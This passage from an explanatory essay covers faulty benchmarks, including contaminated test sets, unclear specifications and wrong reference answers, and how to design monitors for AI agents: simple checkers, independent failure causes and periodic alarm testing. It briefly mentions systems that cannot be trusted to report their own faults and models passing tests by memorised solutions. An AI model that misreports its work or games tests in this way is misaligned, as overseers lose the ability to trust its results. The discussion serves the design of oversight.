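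The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers a solution may pass the test without being able to solve similar problems, so the benchmark can make a system look better than it is, as well as worse.

A test can also be wrong because the specification is unclear. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, some programs measured an angle from the inside and others from the outside. Both methods are mathematically correct, but rounding sometimes made their results differ. The reference program measured from the inside, so outside measurements that gave a different result counted as failures.

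As a system improves, faulty tests cause a growing share of its apparent failures. Suppose 5 out of 100 tests reject correct answers. If the system gets 40 of the other 95 wrong, most of its failures are real. If it gets only one of those 95 wrong, at least half of its failures, and possibly five out of six, come from faulty tests.

### Checking the monitor

If a system can't be trusted to report its own faults, the same may seem true of its monitor, which would then need its own monitor, and so on without end.

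In practice, each new layer of monitoring has fewer faults to catch if the monitor is simpler than the system it checks. A program that looks up a refund in a database may have a few dozen lines, while the agent it checks may rely on a model with billions of parameters. Engineers can read the whole program and test every path through it, and although it can still fail, it has fewer ways to do so.

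A monitor is also more useful if it fails for different reasons from the system. Suppose the system is faulty 2% of the time and the monitor is not working 0.5% of the time. If the causes are independent, both fail at once only 0.01% of the time. If one power supply can stop both, they could fail together as much as 0.5% of the time.

Regular testing limits how long a monitor's own faults go unnoticed. If a monitor breaks once every 100 months on average and the operator tests it every month, each fault lasts about half a month before a test finds it, so the monitor is out of action about 0.5% of the time. With yearly tests, this rises to about 6%. A good test plants a fault in the system and confirms that the alarm reaches the person who has to act on it, because a monitor can detect a fault and still fail to send the alarm.

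These measures still require trust, but only in a few assumptions that people can examine. Those assumptions are much harder to test when the system must be extremely reliable. Knight and Leveson cite an American aviation standard under which critical systems should fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one machine.

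Using two systems doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the standard. But if just 1% of each system's failures also affect the other (β = 0.01), they fail together about once in 10 million hours, 100 times too often. An experiment would have to run for tens of millions of hours to rule this out. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at this level of reliability.

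A simple monitor can't check open-ended work, such as a legal argument. That requires an expert or another complex model, and either might make the same mistake as the system. A monitor also can't determine whether its owner has chosen the right definition of success. If a company counts a support case as solved whenever the customer stops writing, even a perfectly reliable monitor will count customers who gave up as successes.
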